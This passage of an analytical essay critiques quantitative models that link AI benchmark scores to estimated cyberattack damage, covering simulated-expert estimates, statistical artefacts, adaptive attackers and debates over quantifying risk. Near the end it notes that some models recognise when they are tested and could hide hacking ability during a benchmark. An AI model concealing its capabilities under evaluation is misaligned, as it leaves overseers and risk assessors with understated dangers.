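Amateur phishing showed the largest increase at the 2025 level. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI can already write personalised emails and gather information about targets. This is plausible, but neither benchmark measures those skills, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the language model's assumptions.

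Estimated damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they use a distribution with the mean

$$\frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible values and $m$ is the most likely one. If the baseline runs from 0 to 60 gangs and 10 is most likely, the mean is 16.7. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes no difference might answer 10 again, but with a range from 5 to 15. The mean is then 10, and the calculated risk falls by 40% even though the expert predicted no change.

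The uncertainty is large even in the scenario with human experts. The average total risk in that scenario was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a few extreme outcomes pulled it up. The researchers add that damage per attack probably has a heavier tail than this method captures.

### What evidence supports the figures

The evidence is best for the baseline, where incident reports supplied many of the inputs. Each baseline model had one expert reviewer, and the researchers usually accepted the suggested changes, but they warn that reviewers may have stayed too close to the numbers they were shown. Data on the chance of success at each step are rare because criminals don't publish their failed attempts.

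The uplift has much weaker support. Murray and colleagues say no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of the factors. Nine people estimated the uplift for one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, a language model supplied the estimates and one expert checked them for implausible values. The researchers call this use of language models experimental and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

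The methodology paper's abstract nevertheless describes the method as "validated through extensive application" to cyberattacks. The nine applications show that people can carry out the method, but validating it would mean comparing its results with real damage. The same paper says that data on harm from AI are too scarce to make this easy.

AI systems have also become much better at hacking since the researchers made these estimates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports a large increase in cyber capabilities with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Attackers may therefore soon have more capable systems than those behind the results labelled "state of the art" in the December 2025 paper.

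Linking the network to benchmarks makes it easy to enter a higher score. But the highest setting is an AI that solves every task, so two AIs that both do so get the same estimated risk, even if one is far better at attacking real computer networks. The link between scores and damage also assumes that companies defend themselves as they did before.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox has argued that probabilities for an adversary's choices are ill-founded because the adversary responds to what the defender does. A fictional example shows how large the resulting error can be.

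A security team can watch one of two servers each night, and attacks on a watched server always fail. A breach of the customer database costs £3 million, and a breach of the payroll server costs £1 million. In the past, nine attacks in ten were on the database. If the team treats that frequency as fixed, it should watch the database every night and expect to lose

$$0.1 \times £1{,}000{,}000 = £100{,}000 \text{ per attack}$$

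Attackers who notice will all switch to the payroll server, and the loss will be £1 million per attack, ten times the forecast. Like the records of valve servicing, the 90% figure described only what happened under the old policy.

Alternatively, the team can assume only that attackers will choose from a stated set of options, and pick the defence with the best worst case. Here the team should watch the database on three nights in four, chosen at random. An attack on the database then costs £3 million with probability 1/4, and an attack on the payroll server costs £1 million with probability 3/4. Either attack costs £750,000 on average, so attackers gain nothing by switching targets, and the team doesn't have to predict which one they will choose.

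If attackers don't adapt, this protection raises the team's loss per attack from £100,000 to £750,000. The limit also fails if there is a third server that nobody listed. For the ransomware scenario, an analyst could allow any method available to a ten-person gang with $1 million. This assumption is easier to defend than a probability for each method. But if the analyst can't rule out a method that works every time, the upper limit on successful attacks is about nine times the baseline figure.

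Cox's objection is weaker for high-volume crime. Ransomware gangs mostly attack whichever companies have left a flaw open, and an insurer can update the frequencies as the gangs' habits change. For example, Murray and colleagues note that the gang Cl0p was known for both encrypting and stealing data but now increasingly just steals it. The objection is strongest for an attack that a state plans for years against one target, as in Murray and colleagues' two scenarios about electricity networks. Past frequencies are little help in predicting what such an attacker will do once the defence changes.

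The December 2025 models don't represent this contest because they leave out new defences, on the grounds that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. They also can't calculate an uplift for attacks that nobody makes today. Multiplying a baseline of zero attackers by any factor still gives zero, so someone has to guess the new number directly.

### Whether to quantify at all

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing software, doubts that a formal world model is worth the trouble. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that a proof based on such a model doesn't solve the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit." Someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on direct threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and explaining why each item would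 or wouldn't be a problem. This was his personal view, and he supports formal verification as one tool among several.

He was criticizing mathematical proof about AI systems, but his point also applies to SaferAI's models. If a reader doubts that 40% of gangs both steal and encrypt data, or that a hacking exercise predicts real break-ins, running 10,000 simulations gives them no more reason to believe the total. The first two of the six steps are already a form of direct threat modelling, so the dispute is about what the numbers add to it.

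In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues answer that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts ten times the damage and recorded damage doesn't rise, reviewers can see that something is wrong, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to test. The cyber paper adds that numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. This is a familiar defence of explicit assumptions, and the ransomware appendix supports it, because anyone can read there that the researchers counted eight operators out of about 80 and can object to that count.

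The claim that numbers are easy to prove wrong is less convincing here. The forecasts assume that every attacker in the scenario has full access to the AI. If damage doesn't rise, the estimate of how much AI helps attackers may be wrong, or criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools, or the police may have shut down a large operator. A prediction about one step of an attack would be easier to test. Researchers could compare how often professional testers with and without an AI break into copies of the same network. Murray and colleagues favour such experiments but point out that they are expensive, can't cover attacks by leading states, and test only existing AI systems.

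The researchers think their results can still help people set priorities, even though the exact numbers are unreliable. Using the results to find out which assumptions matter most is reasonable, but using them to rank the nine scenarios is risky, because a change in the width of a range can make AI appear to reduce the danger.

Casper and Mindermann wrote the Singapore Consensus with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including two people who co-wrote the December 2025 papers. It recommends more structured risk analysis of the kind used in nuclear safety, which it says is not yet common for AI. But it says that established methods can't estimate an AI model's worst-case risks with high confidence. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower limit on what the model could do, and some models can now recognise when they are being tested. If a model hid its hacking ability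 during a benchmark, a network that takes the score as input would understate the risk.

Murray and colleagues are more optimistic in the methodology paper. They believe that ranges and simulation allow overall conclusions with high confidence, such as being 90% sure that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. But simulation can't make the experts' ranges accurate, and nobody can check whether such claims are calibrated until there is a record of forecasts to compare with real damage.
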